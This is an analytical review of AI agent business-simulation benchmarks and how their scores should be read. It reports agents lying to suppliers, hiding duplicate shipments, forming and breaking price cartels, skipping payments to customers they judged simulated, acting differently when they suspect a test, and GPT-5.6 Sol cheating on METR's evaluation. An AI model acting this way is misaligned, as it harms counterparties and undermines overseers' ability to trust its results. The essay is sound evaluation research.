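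Five runs are even less informative about rare disasters. A model that goes bankrupt in 20% of runs has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing five without a bankruptcy. If a model has no failures in five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone choosing an agent to run a business would want to know that rate as well as the average profit.

### Where the profit comes from

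Andon Labs says that the strongest models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

The steady activity is a clear change from 2025, when every model's use of tools dropped sharply after about 120 days, and it is good evidence of operational coherence over thousands of messages. The harness may explain part of the change, since Andon Labs improved the notes and reminders when it made the business harder. Steady activity may also result partly from success, because an agent with money and customers has more to do than one with an empty machine.

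The prices are better evidence of adaptation, because the agent has to respond to what suppliers tell it. On day 6 of one Opus 5.5 run, the agent was paying $1.35 per soda. It had asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, and the supplier had refused. Thirteen steps later, it wrote to a competing supplier and falsely claimed that it was already paying $1.00. The new supplier matched that price.

This was dishonest, but the agent had changed tactics after a refusal, and the change lowered its costs. If the machine sold ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each would add up to about $1,280 over a year, or about 14% of Opus 5.5's average balance of $9,235.

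But the trace doesn't show that the lie caused the saving. The new supplier might have offered $1.00 to anyone who asked. To find out, an experimenter could restart the simulation from day 6 several times, sending the false email in some runs and an honest request in others. The same method could test a new price or a change of supplier. The leaderboard can't show which revisions helped or hurt the balance, because it reports only the final figure, which combines the effects of thousands of decisions.

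Comparisons between models don't settle this either. According to Andon Labs, Astra never lied and earned the most, while GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and came second. A high score therefore doesn't require deception, though deception may still have helped the models that used it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and performed worse, but its training differed in other ways.

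Some opportunistic tactics became lasting rules. When Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments, it hid them from suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy. An agent may treat suppliers differently if it recognises that they are simulated, so the profit from such tactics may not carry over to real businesses.

The results therefore support the claim that the best agents can keep a simulated business running for a year and make a profit, even when suppliers overcharge or disappear. They don't show how much of that profit depends on learning during the year. A model might do almost as well with a sensible routine it learned in training, such as always asking three suppliers for a quote. A run in which the agent kept its tools but lost its notes every month would help separate the effect of learning during the year from that of training.

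### Competing at the same location

The Arena is a version of Vending-Bench 2 in which several agents each run their own machine at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored only on its own balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a RuntimeWire article, the agents in the July 2026 games knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

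Agents that share a location have a reason to agree not to compete. In the July games, which matched Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agents began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

An invented example shows why an agent might do this, and how its profit depends on its rival's response. Two agents sell the same drink, which costs them $1.50, and have agreed to charge at least $3. At $3, each sells 20 a day and makes a profit of $30. One agent then cuts its price to $2.75, sells 30 a day and makes $37.50. The other sells only 10 and makes $15, so it cuts its price to $2.75 too. Each then sells 20 a day again, but makes only $25.

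The agent that broke the agreement gains $7.50 a day until its rival responds, and then loses $5 a day compared with keeping the agreement. If the rival takes two days to respond, three days of matched prices cancel the gain. Breaking the agreement early in the year therefore loses money unless the rival is very slow to respond or soon agrees to raise prices again. Breaking it in the last few days is profitable because the rival has no time to retaliate. An agent that understands this may keep the agreement for months and deliberately break it at the end of the year.

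For the July models, Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The totals show that Opus 5 was willing to break agreements, but not that it was the least reliable partner. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, and a model that makes more agreements has more chances to break them. The totals also don't distinguish well-timed breaches from impulsive ones.

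Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements, including minimum prices and a division of products between the machines. It also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across the six games. These choices are consistent with an agent that stays coherent by holding firmly to the goal of maximising its balance, even when that leads it to behave badly.

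Some press reports mixed up the Arena results with the single-agent ones. Vending Times, for example, reported that Opus 5 finished the July competition with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that was its score when it ran a business alone. The table lists the two kinds of result separately, with the approximate July balances from TechFeed and the September ones from Andon Labs.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Arena games |
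|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | July |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | July |
| Kimi K3 | – | About $3,200 | July |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September |

Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a business alone, but slightly less when they competed. So its many broken truces didn't give it a clear advantage, though it might have done worse without them. All five models with scores in both settings earned less in the Arena than alone, as expected when rivals share customers and cut prices.

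Models differ in how readily they try to collude on prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The model also made a longer-term plan to sell stock to a competitor until the competitor depended on it, and then dictate the competitor's prices.

None of the three models in the September games colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Its average balance was about $3,100 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in July, but an agent's Arena score depends on its opponents. To measure the improvement, Andon Labs would have to run both models against the same rivals.

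## Simulated companies where consequences arrive late

A business often learns the result of a decision weeks later, from a refund, a bad review or a customer who doesn't renew. Suppose the drinks stand also sells bottled syrup, and customers return bad bottles exactly two weeks after buying them. On 1 June the agent switches to a cheaper supplier whose bottles leak. Refunds stay normal until 14 June and jump on the 15th, so the agent goes back to the old supplier that day. Refunds then stay high for another two weeks, because customers are still returning the leaky bottles. An agent that compares each day's refunds with that day's supplier will wrongly blame the old supplier for them.

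To avoid this mistake, the agent has to trace each refund to its sale date, then accept two weeks of bad figures after making the right decision. Vending-Bench also delays some feedback, but a bad price there shows up in the next day's sales. Five other simulated companies, all published in 2026, rely more heavily on delays.

### The life of an order in MerchantBench

Shi and colleagues based MerchantBench on 98,843 product records from Alibaba's wholesale site, 1688, with a year of real demand data for each product. The agent starts an online store with ¥2,000 in cash, a ¥1,000 deposit and room for 50 products.

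The store holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the store immediately buys it from a supplier and pays for it. The customer's money arrives up to a week after delivery, and so does any refund or bad review. With the simulator's normal delays, about 12 days may pass before an agent learns that an order went wrong. The agent can act every 12 simulated hours, so by then it may have made two dozen rounds of other decisions.

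One bad order can also reduce sales of unrelated products, through the store's rating:

rating = (20 × 4.0 + Σ v·u) / (20 + Σ v).

Each completed order has a score and a weight in the store's rating, and older orders count for less. A normal order scores 4.5 with a weight of 1, and a bad review scores 1 with a weight of 2. If a new store's first result is a bad review, its rating falls from 4.0 to 3.73. Below 3.8, the simulator cuts demand for every product in the store by a fifth. The agent then sees sales fall across the store because of one product it chose weeks earlier. About three normal orders would bring the rating back above 3.8, so an agent that understands the rule can recover quickly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol cut prices on its most reliable products to collect normal orders and raise the rating.

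Shi and colleagues ran each of eight models three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. One harness, ReAct, is a minimal loop around the store's 26 tools. The other, Hermes, adds code execution, planning, memory and reusable skills. Three people with no e-commerce experience also ran a store for the full simulated year, over five real days. The table gives averages for some of the players. A problem order is one with a cancellation, refund, late shipment or similar trouble.

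| Player | Final net assets | Orders | Problem orders | Sustained Window Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | ¥217,610 | 9,442 | 12.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | ¥59,460 | 1,929 | 15.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | ¥52,930 | 3,251 | 9.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | ¥40,890 | 996 | 10.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | ¥35,560 | 1,808 | 11.8% | 31.7% |
| Rule-based program | ¥24,480 | 1,605 | 18.0% | 100% |
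| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | ¥20,660 | 925 | 16.1% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | ¥6,560 | 450 | 14.4% | 30.6% |

The best configuration, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, finished with 27.3% of the human average. The rule-based program, which only removes dead or disrupted products and refills the gaps, beat six of the 16 configurations.

Three people are a small sample, and they used a dashboard instead of the agents' tools, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The humans made less per order than Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, about ¥23 against ¥29, but had almost five times as many orders. They were better at finding products that people wanted at the time. In June, their average product was in more demand than 56% of the catalogue, and by December and January that figure was above 80%. The rule-based program stayed near the middle all year. The agents' handling of refunds doesn't seem to explain the gap,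 because the humans had about as many problem orders.

### Measuring activity and timing

Sustained Window Rate measures whether an agent keeps working. For every 30-day stretch of the year, the experimenters calculate the share of decision points at which the agent used at least one of the store's tools. The rate is the lowest of these shares. An agent that uses tools at every decision point for 11 months and at none for the other month scores 0%, although its average over the year would be about 92%. A 30-day stretch has 60 decision points, so the 11.1% for Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct means that it used a tool at only about seven of them in its least active stretch.

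Checking the bank balance counts as activity, so a high activity rate doesn't mean the agent changed anything. Across the 16 configurations, the correlation between this rate and final net assets is only about 0.31, which could be due to chance. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes earned the most, with an activity rate of 22.2%.

Time-aware Sourcing Gain measures whether the agent changed its products at the right time. Let q be a product's demand percentile in a given month, where 90 means that it is in more demand than 90% of the catalogue. If w is the number of hours the store listed a product in that month and W is the number of hours in the whole year, then

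S = Σ w·q / Σ w and B = Σ W·q / Σ W.

S is the average percentile of the products on sale that month. B is what that average would have been if the store had its full-year product mix every month. The gain is the average of S − B over the year, with more weight on months with more listing hours.

Suppose product A is at the 90th percentile in the first month and the 30th in the second, while product B is at the 30th and then the 90th. An agent that sells only product A in the first month and only product B in the second, for equal hours, has S = 90 in both months. Its mix over the whole period is half product A and half product B, which gives B = 60 in both months and a gain of 30. An agent that sells both products equally throughout, or sells only product A, has a gain of 0. An agent that sells only product B in the first month and only product A in the second, again for equal hours, has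 a gain of −30.

An agent could also score 0 by selling products that stay at the 95th percentile all year, so a low gain isn't always a fault. Runs with a higher gain tended to finish with more money, but that doesn't show that better timing was the cause, since an agent that is better at business in general would probably both time its choices better and earn more.

### How the stores declined

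In the traces that Shi and colleagues describe, some agents linked late problems to the product that caused them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 replaced products that had caused trouble, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left such products on sale after refunds. The human players removed popular but risky products and then searched for similar ones, so they kept the demand and avoided the refunds.

Some agents gradually stopped looking for opportunities and only reacted to events. As Qwen3.7-Max became less active in ReAct, the share of its tool calls spent checking for supplier problems rose from 14% to 34%. In the simulator, this hurts sales slowly, because a new listing becomes more visible for two weeks and then loses almost half its peak exposure over the next 75 days. An agent that keeps the same products and checks them for faults will therefore lose sales even if nothing goes wrong.

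On Day 104, one Kimi K2.6 agent concluded that its store couldn't recover, though it still had options. It then took no action in the store at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points. Similarly, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared that its vending business had failed while it still had most of its money.

False beliefs like the one that led Claude Opus 4.8 to cut its shelf from 47 products to three also harmed other runs. On Day 282, with 83 days left in the year, a Qwen3.7-Max agent concluded that the year would end on Day 285. It stopped filling empty places on its shelf and corrected the mistake only after Day 285 had passed.

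### The harness and luck

Averaged over the eight models, net assets were 53.3% higher in Hermes than in ReAct. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 11.5% and Qwen3.7-Max gained 187.8%, while Kimi K2.6 did 4.1% worse. Hermes adds several features at once, so these results don't show which one helped. The models also used these features differently. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code at the start to turn 50 candidate products into a priced list. Opus 4.8 made 261 memory calls over its three runs, many of them to mark its theories as validated or rejected, but it still acted on the theory that emptied its shelf.

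Results also varied a lot between runs. For Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, the standard deviation was 55.1% of the average, or about ¥33,000. With three runs, the standard error is about ¥19,000, so its lead of ¥6,530 over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard deviation in ReAct was only 3.3% of its average.

### Spending before the money arrives

Late feedback also makes it hard to tell an investment from a loss. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Advertising and development cost money immediately, but subscribers pay monthly, and a research project can take weeks to improve the product. Customers have hidden budgets and standards, and competitors raise those standards over time.

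In its best run, Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 by day 30 but finished with $12.63 million. An agent that took the early fall as proof of failure would have cut the spending that later paid off. Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar. It repeatedly chose to spend less and wait, and its best run ended with about $71,000.

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run above $1 million. Four models went bankrupt in all three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.31 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so its best run was not typical. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all three runs but never got back to their starting balance.

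At the start of every simulated week, the harness deletes the agent's history except for its instructions and a memory file. The agent can still query a database of customers, payments and cancellations. By day 231, Opus 4.8 was using the database to group customers by when they joined, estimate how many in each group would cancel, and forecast the next week's income. The syrup agent needs this kind of matching, and the database makes it possible without a long memory.

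Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own harnesses, made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worse at running this company, and both models took fewer turns per simulated day. The same harnesses had raised the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Learn2Play Bench. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering discouraged the models from working on the business, but they couldn't inspect the harnesses fully.

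They also tried a 50-day version, in which no model finished with more cash than it started with. They conclude that the models are weak even at short-term goals, but that follows only if some strategy can make a profit in 50 days. The slow start of Fable 5's best run suggests that this may be very difficult.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent can go bankrupt while making profitable sales. The agent runs up to four online stores for 365 days and pays for stock in full when it orders. Money from each sale is held for nine days, then moves to a platform wallet, from which the agent must withdraw it. In one example, the agent pays ¥2,447 for 40 items and gets its first cash back on day 16. The run ends if the agent is overdrawn for ten days in a row.

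Fan and colleagues ran each of 18 models five times, and ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two GPT-5.5 agents went bankrupt on day 17, before any of their sales money had reached the wallet. Other agents failed to collect what they had earned. Across all runs, the bank account was overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the wallet held enough to cover the overdraft.

Holding more cash would have prevented some bankruptcies, but it also slows growth. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two biggest earners, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, held the least spare cash on average. An agent therefore has to forecast its payments accurately enough to keep its reserve small.

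### Learning whom to avoid

In YC-Bench, the simulated start-up, some clients secretly make a job at least three times as large. The agent then usually misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the promised reward. These clients offer good money, so the agent can't avoid them by looking at the price.

He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each, starting every run with $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Two others made a profit on average, and the remaining seven lost money. The top three accepted jobs from bad clients at about a quarter of the rate of the next-best model. Opus 4.6 had usually blacklisted these clients by about turn 25, though in one run it accepted a job from a blacklisted client in August.

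He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success, since notes there outlast the 20-turn history. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 and finished with an average of $103,000. The agent can also list its past successes and failures with each client, however old, and its instructions tell it to check that list, so forgetting doesn't fully explain why agents work with bad clients. In one run, Grok 4.20 had six days of money left when it accepted a job from a client whose jobs it had always failed.

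A longer history helped only up to a point. When He and colleagues varied how many past turns the models could see from 20 to 50, three of the four models did best with 30 and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. The exact best lengths are uncertain because each setting had three runs.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products, each available from five suppliers. The agent sees the suppliers' prices immediately but has to infer their quality from later returns and reviews. Agents chose the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the best one 21.5% of the time. Picking at random would find the best one 20% of the time, so the agents made almost no use of the late evidence about quality.

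Agents sometimes set poor prices even after gathering the relevant information. Before 97% of its orders and price changes, GPT-5.5 had looked up every kind of information that Zhang and colleagues considered necessary. Its prices still differed from their estimate of the most profitable price by an average of 18%. The average difference was 2% for a program that could read the simulator's hidden data.

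E-Commerce Bench tests whether agents learn from repeated dealings with honest suppliers. Each supplier has a hidden minimum price that never changes, so a low price an agent gets in March is still possible in June. Fan and colleagues count an overpayment when an agent pays more for an item than its earlier best price. An agent that pays 100, 90 and then 80 never overpays, while one that pays 80, 90 and then 100 overpays by 10 and then by 20. The researchers divide an agent's average overpayment by what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. A ratio below 1 means that prices tended to improve over time, and a ratio above 1 means that they tended to get worse.

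Across 8,647 repeat purchases, 16 of the 18 models had a ratio above 1, and the median was 1.37. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the best ratio, at 0.83. The team that makes Qwen also made the benchmark, so an independent test of that result would be useful.

The agents may have failed to learn, but this measure can't establish that. The harness deletes old messages when the history gets too long, and the agents rarely used their notes (2.1% of tool calls). The suppliers' opening offers also varied between negotiations, and nobody recorded them. Each bargaining message takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day, so an agent with four busy stores might reasonably accept a slightly worse price. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a ratio of 1.22, earned more than any other model.

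### Comparisons with fixed programs

A fixed program is a useful baseline because it shows how much money a player can make without learning from its own results. The strength of the comparison depends on what information the program has.

| Benchmark | What the program knows | Program's result | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MerchantBench | Information also available to agents | ¥24,480 | ¥59,460 (average of three runs) |
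| CEO-Bench | The best advertising channel for each customer group | $15.76 million | $12.63 million (best of three runs) |
| RetailBench | Hidden data about products and suppliers | 131,510 | 24,351 (best run) |

The program in CEO-Bench sets its prices once and concentrates on a single group of customers. It adjusts capacity to recent use and stops optional spending when cash runs low, but otherwise barely changes its approach. It beat every agent, which suggests that a good fixed strategy is enough to do very well in a simulation that Chen and colleagues designed to require constant revision.

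However, the program had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it and kept the one that did best on the same simulated market that the agents faced. The program also read the most effective advertising channel from the simulator's table, while the agents had to discover it. A fairer test would choose the program on one market, run it on another, and give it only the information that the agents could see.

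RetailBench calls its program an oracle because the program has access to information hidden from the agents. The oracle's result shows that the supermarket can make a lot of money, but not that an agent could have found out how. The agents' results are poor even without this comparison. Of the seven models tested, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the supermarket open for all 180 days, and both ended with less than the 30,000 they started with. These results overstate how well the models typically do, because Zhang and colleagues report each model's best run from up to three ways of prompting it.

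YC-Bench compares agents with a much weaker program that always takes the highest-paying job and puts every employee on it. Bad clients pay well, so the program takes their jobs. An agent can beat it with very little foresight.

### What newer models do better

CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench each tested several generations of Claude and GPT models under the same conditions. CEO-Bench reports final cash from the best run, while E-Commerce Bench reports average assets over all five runs, each starting with ¥100,000.

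| Model | CEO-Bench, best run | CEO-Bench, bankrupt | E-Commerce Bench, average | E-Commerce Bench, bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | ¥258,000 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 | ¥259,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | ¥498,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | ¥805,000 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | ¥702,000 | 2 of 5 |
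| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | ¥1,431,000 | 0 of 5 |

The newer models earned more in both simulations. They also stopped going bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench but still did in CEO-Bench, where profits take longer to arrive. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so current models may do better.

Agents also give up entirely less often than they used to. The harness for E-Commerce Bench ends a run if the agent goes three turns without using a tool, and none of the 90 runs ended this way. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 was still revising its plans in the final weeks.

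Many agents still settle into a routine. In E-Commerce Bench, shipping orders, moving to the next day, withdrawing money and putting stock on sale made up 71.8% of all tool calls. Price changes made up 0.66%, and half of the models changed prices fewer than three times a year on average, although demand varied by season. Like the MerchantBench agents that only checked for supplier problems, these agents kept working without reconsidering their approach.

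Agents also continue to ignore late evidence about suppliers. About a quarter of the suppliers in E-Commerce Bench are fraudulent, and some send defective goods that customers return later. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers took a larger share of negotiations late in the year than early. The benchmark makes learning unusually hard because it mixes goods from different suppliers and gives them a single return rate, so an agent would have to buy from one supplier at a time to identify the fraud. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 18.5% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers and still earned the most, while Opus 4.7 sent them almost nothing and finished in the middle.

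### From traces to causes

A trace can show what an agent believed before it acted, but researchers usually know how a run ended when they look for the reason, so they may find a mistake in a bad run and miss the same mistake in a good one. In MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes had the highest average, even though it became less active during the year and one of its agents got the end date wrong.

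A failing store may also cause an agent to become passive. The Kimi K2.6 agent that gave up on Day 104 might have earned little even if it had carried on. Shi and colleagues could test this by restarting that store from Day 104 several times, with and without a message that recovery is possible. They say only that the failures they found "may contribute" to the gap between agents and people.

Zhang and colleagues are similarly careful, calling their analysis of RetailBench "diagnostic rather than causal". Their figures support that caution, since GPT-5.5 returned to only 44% of products within a week of acting on them, compared with 73% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but finished with more than twice the net worth.

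Experiments that change one condition provide stronger evidence. When Chen and colleagues ran CEO-Bench without a competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better. This suggests that rising customer expectations account for much of the simulation's difficulty, though the comparison relied on few runs. No similar experiment has tested whether correcting an agent's false belief would raise its profit.

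A run's trace and the simulator's rules are sometimes enough to show that a decision lost money. Products in MerchantBench don't compete for customers, so Claude Opus 4.8 lost income whenever it removed a profitable product without replacing it. Shi and colleagues would have to rerun the store with a full shelf to find out how much it lost.

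## What can make a sandbox result misleading

Two agents selling drinks could both finish the year with a score of $10,000, even if only one of them revised its strategy. The first might try several prices, settle on $3 and adjust when a rival opens nearby. The other might charge $3 every day because that is a common price for a drink.

A high score doesn't always require adapting. In CEO-Bench, a program that set its prices once earned more than every agent. An early loss can also end a run before the agent has had much chance to adapt. In E-Commerce Bench, two of the five GPT-5.5 agents went bankrupt on day 17, which pulled the average for all five runs down to ¥702,000. If those two ended with almost nothing, the other three must have averaged about ¥1.17 million. Neither average shows how well the bankrupt agents would have adapted in June.

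In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with the founders of Andon Labs, Lukas Petersson argues that money is a good score because it has no ceiling. That helps rank models, but an agent can raise its balance through a better routine or better luck without revising anything.

### Changing only the evidence

An experimenter can isolate revision by changing a hidden rule partway through and checking whether the agent adapts. AdaExploreBench did this, and its best agents worked out much of what had changed, but its tasks are far shorter than a simulated year.

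For a long run, the experimenter could copy the whole business at one point and change only the feedback. For example, on day 100 of the drinks stand, the experimenter could save the agent's history and notes along with the cash and stock, then start 60 copies in three groups of 20.

| Sales after day 100 | What a coherent agent should do |
|---|---|
| As before | Keep its price, apart from planned tests |
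| One bad day, then as before | Keep its price |
| A lasting drop of a quarter | Look for the cause and revise its plan |

The copies share the same past, so any difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from the sales figures. If 6 copies in the first group and 14 in the third change their price, the gap is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14, so the agent is almost certainly responding to the drop. But if 14 copies also change their price after a single bad day, the agent is overreacting.

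Copying a run is easiest when nothing in it is random. Li and colleagues made the outcomes in Learn2Play Bench deterministic so they could replay interactions exactly. In a simulated business, chance events and suppliers' replies will differ between copies, so the experimenter needs more copies.

Sinha and colleagues isolated a single cause in a similar way, but they altered the model's own past answers instead of feedback from an environment. The no-memory control in Learn2Play removes all earlier experience at once, so it shows that experience mattered but not which part of it did.

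The evidence for learning in Learn2Play and for short-term revision in AdaExploreBench comes from comparisons, so it doesn't depend on inferring coherence from a score. The Vending-Bench balances have no such comparison, so they are evidence of endurance rather than revision.

### When the agent suspects a simulation

An agent that believes its customers are imaginary may treat them differently. In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau calls it "simulation observation" when a model remarks, unprompted, that its situation looks artificial, and considers this common now. METR (2026) also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

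In Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But Andon Labs also reports that in an Arena run, the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Suspecting it was in a simulation didn't make the model willing to do just anything, and its stated reasons were a poor guide to what it did next.

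Some claims that a model knew it was in a simulation are guesses. According to a February 2026 news item on Radio Royal's site, Andon's researchers thought Claude Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, and that this was one reason it acted ruthlessly. The same item gives a simpler explanation, that the model had instructions to do whatever it took to make money.

In a 2026 talk, Petersson showed a chart that he credited to an Anthropic system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. The chart plots how strongly four Claude models voiced awareness of being tested against how badly they behaved. The awareness scale goes up to 10, but the axis covers only 1.0 to 2.2, so the models voiced little suspicion on average. Petersson takes the chart to mean that awareness changes behaviour, but the chart alone can't establish that because the models differ in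 other ways too.

Andon Labs has better evidence from changing the agent's instructions. Its other founder, Axel Backlund, told Latent Space that the company once added a statement to Vending-Bench that the agent was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. The agent then behaved worse, though Backlund gave no figures. The result also doesn't show which of the two claims changed the behavior, because an agent told that it can't hurt anyone may take this as permission to behave badly. A cleaner test would tell some agents only that the business is simulated, and others only that nobody will be harmed.

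An experimenter can also change what a model believes without telling it anything. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition, which builds coding agents, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it wrongly believed its context window was nearly full. Cognition gave the model a million-token window but let it use only 200,000 tokens, and the shortcuts stopped. In a long run, an agent with this false belief could look as if it had lost interest in its goal.

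Counting an agent's remarks about simulations misses any suspicion the agent doesn't write down. Researchers at Anthropic also doubt that asking the model afterwards is reliable, since nobody knows how well it can judge realism. They instead pair a test transcript with one from real use and measure how often the test transcript is judged more realistic. A rate near 50% would mean the two are hard to tell apart. The rate measures only how convincing the test is, and a model could see through the test without behaving differently.

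If an agent knows it is in a simulation, that casts more doubt on findings about its honesty than on findings about its endurance. An agent that tracks stock and pays its bills for 365 simulated days has done that work whether or not it thinks the customers are real. But it may behave more or less honestly in a real business than it did in the simulation. Petersson told Latent Space that OpenAI's models behaved well in Vending-Bench, but that they might just be better at hiding bad behaviour.

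### Copies of real businesses

Backlund and Petersson's company also runs real businesses, including a shop and several radio stations. To make a test more convincing, it copies one of these businesses at a chosen moment and simulates everything that happens afterward. The agent keeps its real history, including months of messages from real people.

Andon Labs used this method after a radio agent built on Gemini played "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, at a listener's request. The company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. In some trials, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care before playing it.

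Repeating the scenario 25 times addresses the biggest problem with testing agents in real businesses, where each event happens only once. After the original incident, nobody could say whether Gemini would do the same thing 5% of the time or 95%. Twenty-five trials are enough to distinguish those rates but not to rule out rare failures. A model that refuses all 25 times could still comply up to 11% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

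Petersson said copying the shop reduces simulation awareness "dramatically", but he gave no figures. He claimed only that the first few turns are impossible to tell from reality. During his talk, he asked an agent in a fresh copy of the shop whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real store. He took this as a sign that the copy had worked, because models that suspect a simulation usually say so when asked. However, one answer can't rule out that the agent suspected a simulation and didn't say so.

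A copy is therefore better for testing a single decision than for simulating another six months of business. The longer it runs, the more of the history is simulated, and the more chances the agent has to notice the simulation. In the radio comparison, the other models presumably received a history that Gemini had created. Menon and colleagues found that models can pick up habits from another agent's record, so some of these models' answers might have been different if they had run the station from the start.

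The radio experiment gave different models the same request. To test strategy revision, Andon Labs could instead vary the feedback to a single model, for example by giving half the copies of its shop a month of falling sales. The agent would then be revising a strategy it had developed with real customers.

OpenAI uses a related method called Deployment Simulation, in which a new model continues past conversations with real users. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That is a very low rate for a chatbot, but a Vending-Bench 2 run can take 6,000 messages, so an error that rare would still occur in about 3% of runs of that length. This would matter to an owner if the error could end the business.

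### Cheating and the time horizon

A high score is also misleading if the agent got it by exploiting the test. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. The model's 50% time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted those attempts.

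| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while the longest of METR's tasks takes a person about a day. The 270-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation far beyond anything the model attempted.

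An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the experimenter counts cheating. Suppose an agent tries a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the experimenter discards those attempts.

Each method depends on an assumption about what the agent would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes the agent would have failed anyway, which is too harsh if it could have done some of the tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how well the agent can get a passing score rather than how well it can do the task. Discarding the attempts inflates the result if the agent cheats mostly when it is stuck. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

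METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That judgment best fits the lowest estimate, since Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

An agent that cheats steadily for hours to get a passing score may be perfectly coherent, but it is no longer pursuing the goal the experimenter had in mind. METR also warns that if future models appear to cheat far less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

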